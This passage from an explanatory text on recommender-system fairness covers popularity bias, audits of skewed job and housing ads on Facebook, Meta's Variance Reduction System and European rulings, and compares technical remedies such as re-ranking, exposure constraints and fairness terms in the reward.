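*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that all but one of the personalised music algorithms in one study intensified popularity bias for women. The best evidence that reward training harms users is the loss of accuracy, described earlier, among people who wanted moderately popular items, because it concerns items they actually chose.

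### Creators and sellers

A group of sellers can be under-exposed relative to its share of the catalogue or relative to demand for its products. Suppose small makers supply 60% of a shop's products and would get 30% of sales if every shopper considered every product. If they get 20% of exposure, they are under-exposed by both standards. At 45%, they are under-exposed relative to the catalogue but over-exposed relative to demand.

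Comparing exposure with catalogue share requires only counting, but it makes almost any recommender look unequal. In the film study by Abdollahpouri and colleagues, every algorithm except random choice had many films that it almost never recommended. Catalogue share is also a poor measure of how much exposure a seller deserves, because a seller could multiply its share by listing the same product ten times. On Kuaishou, this standard would entitle accounts that mass-produce reposted clips to more exposure.

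Exposure is harder to compare with demand, because the platform has little evidence about items it rarely shows. The fall of more than a third in views of new videos at Kuaishou doesn't measure how many of those videos people would have wanted. Google's exploration experiment is more informative, because many of the videos it promoted later succeeded, which suggests that they had been under-exposed relative to demand.

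Differences by creators' gender or region are even harder to establish. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) points out that common rating datasets tend to lack the information needed to tell which social groups of providers a recommender treats unfairly. If popularity correlates with a trait such as an author's gender, a recommender that favours popular books also favours one group of authors, and researchers can't detect this from a dataset that doesn't record the trait.

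### Job and housing ads on Facebook

Advertising offers better evidence about social groups because anyone can buy ads and look at who receives them. Facebook runs an auction to choose the ad with the highest total value, which depends on the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will respond, and the ad's quality. Predicted clicks can therefore influence who sees a job ad, much as they influence who sees a video.

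Either the advertiser's targeting or the platform's choices may skew an ad's audience. To separate the two, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran Facebook ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content and the page each ad linked to. The ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so differences between their audiences had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

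Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers estimated race using North Carolina's voter records, which include it. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported. For the housing ads, they also ran each ad with the areas swapped, so that local differences in demand wouldn't be mistaken for racial ones.

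The job ads covered eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others reached one that was only 51% Black. A generic ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was about 72% Black, so the unusual housing ads were those that reached relatively few Black users.

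In another test, Ali and colleagues examined whether these skews came from viewers' reactions or from Facebook's advance predictions. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but software could still read the picture. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 58% men for the masculine images and 44% men for the feminine ones, and the invisible versions did not differ significantly from the visible ones. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and choosing audiences accordingly.

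Whether this is reward hacking depends on the advertiser's goal. If the advertiser wants clicks and men are more likely to click on ads for lumber jobs, showing those ads to men serves that goal. If the employer wants the best applicants of either sex, it could get more clicks but miss good candidates who never see the ad. Ali and colleagues didn't measure applications, so their results show the skew but not whether it hurt employers.

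### Gaps caused by prices

Some skews are unrelated to predicted interest. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised careers in science and technology. More men than women saw the ads, although women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed this to advertisers competing harder for women's attention, which makes it more expensive.

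For example, suppose women click on 1.5% of displays and men on 1%, but a display to a woman costs 2 cents and a display to a man costs 1 cent. Each click from a woman then costs $1.33 and each click from a man costs $1.00, so a system that maximises clicks for a fixed budget will favour men.

Ali and colleagues tested whether auction prices could explain the gender skew by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high budgets. This fits the idea that ads with small budgets lose more of the auctions to reach women, which cost more to win. The skew can arise even when click predictions are accurate, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove it.

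### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads. Meta settled within a week, according to the US Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group g, the eligible ratio is the group's share of the target audience, weighted by how many ads of any kind each person saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's displays. The system then calculates

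variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g)|.

The variance is the share of displays that would have to move to another group for the racial mix of displays to match that of the eligible audience. If the eligible audience is 50% white, 20% Black, 20% Hispanic and 10% other, and those groups receive 62%, 12%, 18% and 8% of displays, the variance is 12%. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

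*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's system reduces variance. Before each auction, a model receives a summary of the user's activity that leaves out race and gender, along with data on which groups have been shown the ad too rarely. It then decides whether to raise the ad's bid. A raised bid puts the ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The model learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases when the ad is shown to under-served groups and decreases when it is shown to over-served groups. Separate models handle gender and race, and the bid stays the same if they disagree.

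In a two-week test, a version of VRS that could also lower bids reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if VRS achieves its goal, the result is the same as using race and gender directly, even though the system avoids using them for individual users.

The settlement set these minimum shares of housing ads that must stay within each limit on variance:

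| Displays of the ad | Gender, within 5% | Gender, within 10% | Estimated race, within 5% | Estimated race, within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 300 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

Meta launched VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and later extended it voluntarily to job and credit ads. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) says that an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, verified twice that year that the company had met the agreed standards. Guidehouse issued three more reports in 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

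### Objections to the system

Meta can meet the targets without showing housing ads to more people. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the formula counts displays instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. The fairness measure is itself a proxy, so a system trained on it could raise the score without widening access.

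The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on those, and assumed that housing ads vary in size to a similar degree. If Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the 10% limit for race allows, the rule would not cover 79% of all displays. This calculation shows a loophole in the settlement but doesn't show that Meta has used it.

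To test VRS, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. The ads were for products such as golf and insurance, because running an unlabelled housing ad would break Meta's rules. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without VRS and always below 10% with it. However, they had no access to the true eligible ratios and estimated them by averaging the audiences of the VRS ads, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. The test is better evidence that VRS makes the audiences of different ads more alike than that it brings them close to the true eligible ratios.

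With VRS, each $20 ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons for a hair product ad that normally went mostly to Black women, both groups lost exposure, so the gap narrowed partly because the ad was shown less overall.

This loss seems avoidable. Splitting the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women usually reached more people in every group than a single VRS campaign did. Advertisers often don't know people's race, but Meta could use the estimates it already makes.

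VRS also had much less effect outside housing. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. This comparison used only one ad and three audiences, so it suggests a problem but is weak evidence about job ads in general.

Critics also doubt the official checks. Albert's *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads* quotes Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, who objects that Guidehouse reviewed spreadsheets from Meta without access to its internal data. The spreadsheets didn't show how many users had an unknown race or gender. Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) criticizes VRS for ignoring other grounds for discrimination, such as disability, and people who face discrimination on two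 grounds at once. VRS also doesn't cover education ads, although *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) includes education among the fields where US discrimination law makes skewed delivery a concern.

### Rulings in Europe

European regulators have since ruled on job ads. When the campaign group AlgorithmWatch advertised a truck-driving job in Germany, Facebook showed the ad to 4,864 men and 386 women, Albert reports. Another group, Global Witness, found similar patterns in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. Ads for mechanic jobs went mainly to men, and ads for preschool teaching jobs went mainly to women.

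Global Witness's findings led to complaints in both countries. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains that the Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination, which doesn't require intent to exclude women. The broadcaster KVIA reports that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate.

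France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination in a ruling of 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta disputes the ruling.

### When unequal exposure is unfair

An invented case best illustrates the arguments for different standards. A forestry company pays to show a job ad 100 times. The platform can show it to 500 men, 50 of whom would want the job, and 500 women, 10 of whom would. The platform knows only each person's gender.

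| Rule for dividing displays | Men / women | Chance that an interested man sees the ad | Chance that an interested woman sees it | Interested people reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most clicks | 100 / 0 | 20% | 0% | 10 |
| In proportion to group interest | 83 / 17 | 17% | 3% | 8.7 |
| Equal shares | 50 / 50 | 10% | 10% | 6 |

The merit-based view holds that exposure should follow relevance, which favours the second rule. That rule avoids turning a difference in interest into total exclusion, and it wastes fewer displays than equal shares. But it makes an interested woman five times less likely to see the ad than an equally interested man, only because other women are less interested. Interest in clicking also isn't the same as ability to do the job.

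The equal-share view gives both of them the same chance but reaches fewer interested people. Timmaraju and colleagues explain that VRS can fit either of two common fairness standards. If everyone in the target audience counts as qualified, the standard is equal opportunity, under which qualified people have the same chance whatever their group. If targeting is only a rough guess at who is suitable, the standard is demographic parity, which ignores qualifications.

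The user-choice view is based on what people themselves want. If the platform let people say they were looking for forestry work, it could show the ad to all 60 interested people and still have 40 displays left. The rules in the table conflict because the platform guesses what individuals want from their group's average. Imana and colleagues suggest a simpler control that would let people switch off relevance ranking for job, housing and credit ads but keep it for other ads.

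Ali and colleagues found that an ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. They accept that relevance ranking could be working as intended here. A Black country fan might miss an album as a result, but missing a job or a home is a much greater loss. The case for equal shares is therefore stronger for job and housing ads than for entertainment ads, where matching each person's taste usually serves people better.

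User choice has limits too. A woman who has never considered forestry wouldn't ask for forestry ads, but seeing one might make her consider it.

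## General remedies: re-ranking, exposure constraints and penalties in the reward

Once a platform has decided what counts as fair or varied, its engineers can build that standard into the recommender by reordering a finished list, setting rules for dividing exposure, or changing what the model learns. Most of these methods work with any recommender that scores items, whether it was trained on clicks, CF scores or preference pairs.

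### Re-ranking a scored list

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds a list one item at a time. At each step it picks the item with the highest value of

λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity to the closest item already in the list.

Suppose a recommender gives the best-selling shampoo a relevance of 0.90, a nearly identical shampoo 0.85 and the rosemary oil 0.60. The shampoos have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the oil has a similarity of 0.2 to each shampoo. The best-seller ranks first. With λ = 0.7, the other shampoo then scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 and the oil scores 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the oil ranks second. With λ = 0.8, the other shampoo would rank second, scoring 0.50 to the oil's 0.44.

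If λ is too low, the list fills up with irrelevant items. With λ = 0.2, a beard trimmer with a relevance of 0.1 and no similarity to the shampoo scores 0.02 and ranks above the oil, which scores −0.04.

A determinantal point process, which YouTube has used on its home page, scores a whole set of items at once. For two items with relevances q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the score is

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²).

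The two shampoos score 0.11 together, while the best-seller and the oil score 0.28. For larger sets, the determinant of the table of similarities replaces 1 − s². It is zero if one item adds nothing to the others. Suppose the shampoo and the oil have a similarity of 0, and a gift set containing both has a similarity of 0.71 to each. The determinant for all three is zero, so the three never appear in the same list. MMR would penalise the gift set only for its similarity to one of them. Finding the exact best set takes too long for a large shortlist, so systems usually build the set greedily, much as MMR does. Neither method compares different users' lists, so either can give everyone the same varied list.

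Calibrated re-ranking, which Harald Steck proposed in 2018, aims for the proportions in the user's own history. It looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − w) · total relevance − w · C,

where C is the distance between history and recommendations defined earlier. Take the viewer whose history is 70% romance and 30% action, and suppose that every romance has a relevance of 0.9 and every action film 0.8. The possible lists of ten compare like this:

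| Romances / action films | Total relevance | C | Value with w = 0.5 | Value with w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 0 | 9.0 | 1.13 | 3.933 | 0.893 |
| 9 / 1 | 8.9 | 0.15 | 4.375 | 1.661 |
| 8 / 2 | 8.8 | 0.03 | 4.386 | 1.738 |
| 7 / 3 | 8.7 | 0 | 4.350 | 1.740 |

Ranking by relevance alone would give her ten romances. With w = 0.5 she gets two action films, and with w = 0.8 she gets three, as in her history. Relevance falls by about 2% to 3%. It would fall further if the model were less sure that she likes action films.

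The categories can also be popularity levels instead of genres. Holzleitner and colleagues calibrated recommendations to the popularity levels in each user's history. They also tested xQuAD, which divides items into two groups, the most popular items that together account for 80% of interactions and the long tail. It then adds a bonus for items from whichever group is underrepresented in the list.

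### Dividing exposure with a linear programme

Re-ranking each list separately can't guarantee a group of sellers a particular share of attention. Singh and Joachims do this by varying the order between users. Write P(i, j) for the probability that item i appears at rank j, u(i) for its relevance and v(j) for the attention at that rank. A linear programme finds the probabilities that maximise

Σ u(i) · P(i, j) · v(j).

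The probabilities must add up to 1 for each item and for each rank. The fairness rule is also a linear constraint, so standard software can solve the problem.

For a shampoo with a relevance of 0.6 and an oil with a relevance of 0.5, equal treatment means exposure in the ratio 6 to 5. First place gets an attention of 1 and second place 0.63. If the shampoo comes first with probability x, the condition is

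(0.63 + 0.37x) ÷ 0.6 = (1 − 0.37x) ÷ 0.5,

which gives an x of about 0.70. The shop therefore shows the shampoo first to 70% of visitors and the oil first to 30%. Total usefulness falls by only 1.2% compared with always showing the shampoo first.

With more items, software has to turn the table of probabilities into actual rankings. It finds a ranking that places every item in a position where its probability is above zero, gives that ranking as much weight as the table allows, subtracts that weight from the table and repeats. For n items, a mixture of at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings is enough. The limit is 26 for the six job applicants in the earlier example, but demographic parity there needs only two. Singh and Joachims suggest choosing the ranking by a code computed from the user's identity, so that each user sees the same order when they reload the page.

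Sometimes no ranking satisfies the rule. If the shampoo were eight times as relevant as the oil, it should get eight times the exposure, but first place gets only 1.6 times as much attention as second. This limit is less strict when users see only the top k items, because everything below gets no attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* extends the programme to that case, which also reduces its size. For the 7,819 products in the Beauty data, a top ten requires about 78,000 probabilities per user, compared with about 61 million for a full ranking.

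*Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the programme to ordinary recommenders, re-ranking only each user's top 200 items to save computing time. On data from Etsy, an online marketplace, the programme reduced popular items' share of one recommender's top 20 from 93.8% to 44.8%, but NDCG@20 fell from 6.68% to 3.32%. On MovieLens, with another recommender, it left popular films' share at 100%, probably because the top 200 contained no unpopular films to promote, and NDCG@20 still fell from 6.51% to 4.63%.

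### Correcting exposure over time

The linear programme needs relevance scores, but a live platform is still learning them, and it may give some items too little exposure in the meantime. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, propose a controller called FairCo that makes up for this later. For each visitor, it sorts items by

estimated relevance + λ · deficit.

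The deficit is a running total of how far the item's group has fallen behind the leading group in exposure divided by relevance.

Suppose a shampoo has a relevance of 0.51 and an oil 0.49, with λ = 0.01. Each visitor who sees the shampoo first adds 1 ÷ 0.51 − 0.63 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.67, to the oil's deficit. After three visitors the deficit is 2.02 and the bonus is 0.0202, slightly more than the 0.02 difference in relevance. The fourth visitor therefore sees the oil first, which reduces the deficit by 0.80. In the long run, about 54% of visitors see the shampoo first. The deficit never rises above 2.7, so the average unfairness per visitor is below 0.003 after 1,000 visitors and keeps shrinking.

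Morik and colleagues prove that unfairness in exposure shrinks in this way for any positive λ, however unfair past exposure was. The proof assumes that relevance estimates have settled and that putting a group at the top is enough to let it catch up. They tested the controller on a simulated news site with 30 left- and right-leaning articles, and on 100 films from five studios. In both tests, unfairness fell substantially and NDCG fell slightly. On the news site, the linear programme took far more computing than the controller, and they found no evidence that it did better.

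A small λ should also reduce relevance only slightly when rankings are personalized, because it reorders items mainly for visitors who like them almost equally. A large λ makes the ranking swing back and forth. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once the bonus exceeds 1, a group that is behind goes above the leading group no matter what the visitor wants.

Someone also has to decide what to equalise. FairCo can balance clicks instead of exposure, but in the film test this could make exposure less fair.

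### Adding a term to the reward

These methods leave the model's training unchanged. With reinforcement learning, engineers can instead add the missing goal to the reward, for example as

reward = accuracy + a · diversity − b · popularity.

*Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train GPTRec for accuracy together with more diversity or less popularity bias. Before this stage, GPTRec learns to imitate an existing recommender. It generates a list item by item, so each choice can depend on what is already in the list. The paper reports that GPTRec balances accuracy and these other goals better than BERT4Rec, a standard model, combined with greedy re-ranking such as MMR.

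A diversity bonus added to the reward is also a proxy, so the policy can hack it. Suppose the reward is the chance of a click plus 0.1 for every new category in the list. A garden hose with a 0.5% chance of a click then earns 0.105, while a second hair product with a 6% chance earns 0.06. The policy learns to end every list with a hose, printer ink and a dog lead, which gives it a perfect diversity score. It would work better to double the click probability in the reward for items from new categories. The hose would then earn only 0.01, while a face cream with a 4% chance of a click would earn 0.08 and beat the hair product. But this relies on accurate click predictions for unfamiliar items, where the model has the least data.

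A policy can also meet exposure targets in ways that lose as few clicks as possible. If small makers must get 40% of the places in a top ten, it can give them places seven to ten, which receive only 27% of the attention by the usual formula. Weighting places by attention prevents this, but the policy can still choose which shoppers see the small makers' products. Suppose replacing the shampoo with the oil lowers the chance of a click from 10% to 5% for a keen shopper and from 1% to 0.5% for someone who rarely clicks on anything. A policy trained on clicks will meet the quota by showing the oil to people who rarely click, so small makers get their exposure but few sales.

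Ge and colleagues' own method, MoFIR, has a fairness reward open to this kind of gaming. It depends on the share of long-tail items in the list, with a margin meant to discourage overdoing it, and ignores both their rank and their relevance. The model receives the weights on utility and fairness as an input, so one trained model can produce any balance between them. Its top-20 results were:

| Weight on utility | MovieLens: popular items | MovieLens: NDCG | Etsy: popular items | Etsy: NDCG |
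| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% | 14.7% | 82.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 89.4% | 14.4% | 63.7% | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 22.6% | 1.6% | 23.0% | 4.4% |

On MovieLens, the first reduction in popular films barely reduced utility, but the model with the lowest weight on utility met the fairness goal with films that were hardly better than random ones. Its top 20 contained 1.55% of the films that a user went on to choose, while 20 films picked at random from the catalogue of 1,682 would contain about 1.2%. On Etsy, the model with the lowest weight on utility still did clearly better than chance.

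### Constraints on secondary goals

A fixed weight in a combined reward can let a frequent signal outweigh a rare one. Every video a person watches produces watch time, but most people share or comment on very few. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) address this at Kuaishou in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*. They first train a policy only for interactions such as shares and comments, then train the main policy for watch time, with a KL penalty for moving away from the interaction policy. The best policy has the same form as in ordinary reward training, with the interaction policy as the reference model and the penalty's weight, λ, in place of β.

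In a one-day live test, the changes from the ranking model then in use were:

| Training | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One combined reward | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two stages | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage method gained more watch time than the combined reward and, unlike the combined reward, didn't reduce shares. But it doesn't guarantee a minimum for any secondary goal, because it only keeps one policy near another. Comments fell, although by less than the 1% that Kuaishou treats as significant for interactions. Stronger constraints didn't always help, since very small or large values of λ both reduced interactions in offline tests.

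An explicit minimum can be hard to set and enforce. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, kept the weight fixed in a competing method because they found it hard to specify how strict the constraint should be. Engineers could replace the interaction policy with one trained to promote new creators, but these experiments didn't measure diversity or fairness. A minimum for a group of creators would also be harder to enforce than a rule about each user, because it would depend on the recommendations made to all users together.

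### Reweighting examples and changing item codes

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to add a term to, but engineers can give some training examples more weight. If niche products account for 20% of purchases and should carry 40% of the total weight, each niche example gets a weight of 2 and every other example 0.75. Jiang, Bao and colleagues, who introduced the MGU measure in their study of item-side fairness, proposed a method of this kind called IFairLRS, which can also re-rank the output.

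*Echoes in Filter Bubble* compares IFairLRS with a new method called Ghost, which changes the item codes. Both build on LLM recommenders that recommend an item by generating its code, called a semantic ID. A niche item may have to compete with popular ones at several positions in the code. Suppose training exaggerates the popular items' odds by a factor of 1.5 at each of three positions. The niche item's odds are then about 3.4 times too low.

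Ghost gives codes to the most popular 20% of items first. Each niche item then gets the full code of the most similar popular item, plus a few extra tokens. If a best-selling coconut oil is 17-203-60-2, the rosemary oil might become 17-203-60-2-5-31. The model now chooses between the two only once, when it either stops after the shared code or continues, so the same bias lowers the niche item's odds by a factor of only 1.5.

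During training, Ghost also penalizes the model for giving a high probability to the codes of similar popular items when the correct item is niche.

The table compares these methods with LC-Rec, a standard LLM recommender. "Added examples" means training on extra copies of users' histories in which similar niche items replace some of the popular ones. All figures are HR@10, and "niche" covers the least popular 80% of items:

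| Method | Instruments: all | Instruments: niche | Arts: all | Arts: niche | Games: all | Games: niche |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LC-Rec | 0.1046 | 0.0040 | 0.1095 | 0.0269 | 0.0938 | 0.0244 |
| Added examples | 0.1039 | 0.0105 | 0.1021 | 0.0306 | 0.0822 | 0.0282 |
| IFairLRS, reweighting | 0.1072 | 0.0081 | 0.1022 | 0.0191 | 0.0907 | 0.0228 |
| IFairLRS, reweighting and re-ranking | 0.1053 | 0.0110 | 0.1005 | 0.0248 | 0.0877 | 0.0315 |
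| Ghost | 0.1017 | 0.0173 | 0.1000 | 0.0393 | 0.0840 | 0.0392 |

Reweighting alone doubled accuracy for niche items on the instruments data but lowered it on the other two datasets. Ghost was the most accurate for niche items on all three, but its overall accuracy was about 7% lower than LC-Rec's on average. On the instruments data, LC-Rec recommended 24,212 popular items and 560 niche ones, while Ghost recommended 15,372 and 9,400. Niche recommendations rose almost 17-fold, but HR@10 for niche items rose only about fourfold. These counts don't measure how many different niche items were recommended.

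The new codes reduced the average popularity of recommended items more than the penalty did. Adding the penalty raised average popularity from 268 interactions to 358 with ordinary codes, but lowered it from 236 to 210 with the new codes. Even with the new codes, average popularity rose again as the penalty's weight increased from 0.1 to 0.5.

The paper's formula suggests that the penalty can backfire by shifting probability to other popular items, much as penalties on bad items can in GRPO.

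### When accuracy really falls

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a model can't tell who wants the less popular product. The size of the loss depends on the model a platform starts from. With a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, Ghost was more accurate overall than LC-Rec (HR@10 of 0.1025 against 0.0983), but with 8 billion parameters it was less accurate (0.1109 against 0.1170).

Comparisons between algorithms don't show a fixed trade-off between accuracy and catalogue coverage either. In the simulations by Holzleitner and colleagues, the most accurate algorithms covered relatively little of the catalogue. But two others, a simple method based on similar users and a neural network called Mult-VAE, had some of the widest coverage and medium to high accuracy.

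An apparent loss can also come from the test data. Suppose 5% of shoppers would buy the oil if they saw it and 4% would buy the shampoo, but the old recommender showed the shampoo to 900 people and the oil to 100. The log then contains 36 purchases of shampoo and 5 of oil. In an offline test on this log, always recommending the shampoo is right 88% of the time and always recommending the oil only 12%. But if each were shown to 1,000 shoppers, the oil would sell 50 bottles and the shampoo 40. Correcting for how many people saw each item, as described earlier, would recover the right figures.

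Morik and colleagues could measure this problem because they knew the true preferences of their simulated news readers. Of the three methods they compared, ranking by raw click counts gave the worst recommendations, and it left exposure very unfair. Estimates from raw clicks of how many readers wanted an article were off by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more data didn't help. Correcting for how many readers saw each article made the error approach zero and gave the best rankings, but exposure was only slightly fairer. FairCo then removed most of the unfairness but slightly reduced accuracy. It was still both fairer and more accurate than ranking by raw clicks, so fairness was traded against accuracy only in the step from the corrected rankings to FairCo.

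The evidence for this comes from a simulation, but the live test of exploration at Google is consistent with it, since variety and the number of satisfied users rose together. The large losses on MovieLens and Etsy are harder to interpret because both datasets record what people chose under earlier conditions, so they may exaggerate the harm of recommending unfamiliar items. Even if they do, a model that does little better than chance is not acceptable.

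### Whether the gains survive retraining

Re-ranking changes what users click on, and the model later learns from those clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues found lasting gains on a dense film dataset only with strong re-ranking, using weights of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The re-ranking method xQuAD was often more effective than popularity calibration. On the sparse dataset of consumer products, the accuracy gap between popular and unpopular items could widen over time for one algorithm.

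iALS, one of the most accurate algorithms, recommended items with a low average popularity but almost never showed any from the long tail. It favoured moderately popular items, so a platform that tracked only average popularity would have missed the near absence of niche ones.

These simulations are probably too favourable to re-ranking. The simulated users pick at random from their lists and nearly always rate their choice highly, so a niche item on the list is as likely to get a good rating as a hit. Real people may ignore the niche items. That seems to have happened on YouTube Music, where a bonus for recent releases stopped working within days.

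FairCo keeps correcting as data come in, which should make it more durable. Morik and colleagues began some simulations with a block of readers who all leaned right, followed by an equally large block who leaned left, before switching to a balanced mix. After 3,000 readers, the method that counted clicks still favoured the side with the head start. FairCo corrected both the click data and the exposure, which kept unfairness low however long the head start had lasted.

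### Acting after training or on the reward

Re-ranking is easy to adjust because a platform can change a weight and compare the results the same day, without retraining a large model. But a re-ranker can only use items on the shortlist, and a model trained to favour popular items may keep leaving the same products off it. Because re-ranking doesn't change that model, it may also have to correct the same bias for every request.

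Changing the training can fix the cause of the problem. Centring CF scores per item, using the model's own recommendations as rejected items, and adding survey answers all improve what the model learns about individual tastes. Kuaishou's discount on reposted clips instead steers the model towards the platform's own target. All four methods require retraining whenever the goal changes.

Ge and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of the two approaches, because they applied both to the same base models. One used the linear programme after training. The other, an existing method called Multi-FR, trained for accuracy and fairness together. The table gives top-20 results for two common recommenders, matrix factorisation (MF) and BPR:

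| Model | MovieLens: popular items | MovieLens: NDCG | Etsy: popular items | Etsy: NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MF | 98.2% | 4.71% | 93.8% | 6.68% |
| MF, linear programme | 91.0% | 4.37% | 44.8% | 3.32% |
| MF, joint training | 70.4% | 4.57% | 83.5% | 6.67% |
| BPR | 99.8% | 5.79% | 90.8% | 7.34% |
| BPR, linear programme | 90.7% | 4.33% | 45.3% | 3.84% |
| BPR, joint training | 84.2% | 5.05% | 73.0% | 6.21% |

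On MovieLens, joint training reduced popular films' share more and lost less accuracy. On Etsy, it also lost less accuracy but changed the recommendations far less, so neither approach was clearly better. The results need some caution because the shortlist of 200 limited the linear programme, and several of joint training's scores on F1, another accuracy measure, are identical to those of the unmodified models, which looks like a copying error.

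*End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) combines the two by placing the linear programme inside the training process. The model predicts how relevant each item is, the programme turns these predictions into the best ranking policy within a set limit on unfairness, and training adjusts the model based on the result. The model therefore learns the scores that work best under that limit, which still holds when the system is in use. The limit applies to calculated exposure, so the platform still needs a good estimate of where people look.
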